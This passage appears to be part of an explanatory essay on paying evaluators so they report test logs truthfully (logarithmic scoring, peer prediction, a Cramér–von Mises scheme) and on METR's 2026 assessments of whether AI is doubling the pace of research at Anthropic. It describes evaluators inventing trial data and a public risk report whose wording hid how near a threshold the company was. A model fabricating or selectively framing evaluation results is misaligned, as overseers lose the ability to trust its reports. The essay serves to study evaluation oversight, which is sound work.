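If a developer gives more weight or money to longer logs, evaluators have a reason to invent data. The developer can discourage this by scoring each log on how well it predicts the held-out batch. Suppose an evaluator who saw 3 successes in 10 trials enters each result ten times and submits 30 successes in 100 trials. The success rate is the same, but the log now implies much more certainty than the evaluator has. Under the logarithmic score at $1,000 per unit, with a batch of 100, this lowers the evaluator's expected payment by about $1,100.

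That is far more than the cents at stake in the match question, but it may not be enough. If the developer also pays $50 for each logged trial, the 90 invented trials would bring in $4,500.

For buyers with no held-out data, Chen, Shen and Zheng propose in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) paying each provider according to how much their data and the other providers' data reveal about each other. For test logs, colleagues' results would serve as the fresh batch. If 100 genuine trials by colleagues replaced the held-out tasks, copying the results would again cost about $1,100. Submitting real data is then an equilibrium: nobody can expect to gain by faking theirs as long as everyone else is honest.

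*A Cramér–von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) develops rewards based on a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same source. The scheme rewards people for contributing more genuine data and discourages fabrication. It needs weaker assumptions than earlier schemes, which often assumed a particular distribution, such as the Normal.

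Both methods depend on comparing similar data. An evaluator who honestly tested harder tasks than everyone else would look like someone who had made up failures. A developer who paid evaluators this way could drive away the only one who had found a new kind of problem. If all the evaluators know roughly what success rate to expect, perhaps from a published benchmark, they can also agree to invent logs that match it.

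### From replacing researchers to speeding up research

METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and explicitly excluded Mythos Preview. By June, tests were failing to set an upper limit on what newer models could do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

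When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, along with a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication, but readers learned what access METR had and for how long. METR had recommended disclosing the same information for the staff survey.

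Meanwhile, Anthropic had changed the question. Under its July 2026 policy, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company now asks whether it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. This threshold addresses METR's point that progress could speed up without anyone being replaced, and it gives the company something to measure from month to month.

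Anthropic's next risk report, in August, nevertheless repeated a weakness of the staff survey. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public wording was true of that number but hid how close the company was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

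METR published a much larger assessment alongside that review in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR had data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and it also reviewed employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Staff opinion, previously the main evidence, was now one source among several.

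METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate was about two, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

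These figures also cast doubt on Anthropic's estimate, in its February report, that progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year. METR later estimated that the faster pace had begun about four months before that report. Anthropic had said it had low confidence in its estimate, and a few months of data could hardly have settled the question. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

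Readers of METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), face a version of the developer's problem. The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. They list the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, and give a range as well as an estimate, so readers know roughly how confident they are but can't check whether the evidence justifies that confidence. Brinsa notes that the headline figure is what most of the METR staff on the project judged likely. Because they had largely worked from the same material, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of separate investigations would be.

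Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold also covers progress that the company expects but hasn't yet observed, so part of the judgment is a forecast, like the answers to the three-month question in the staff survey, and can't be checked by running tasks on today's models.
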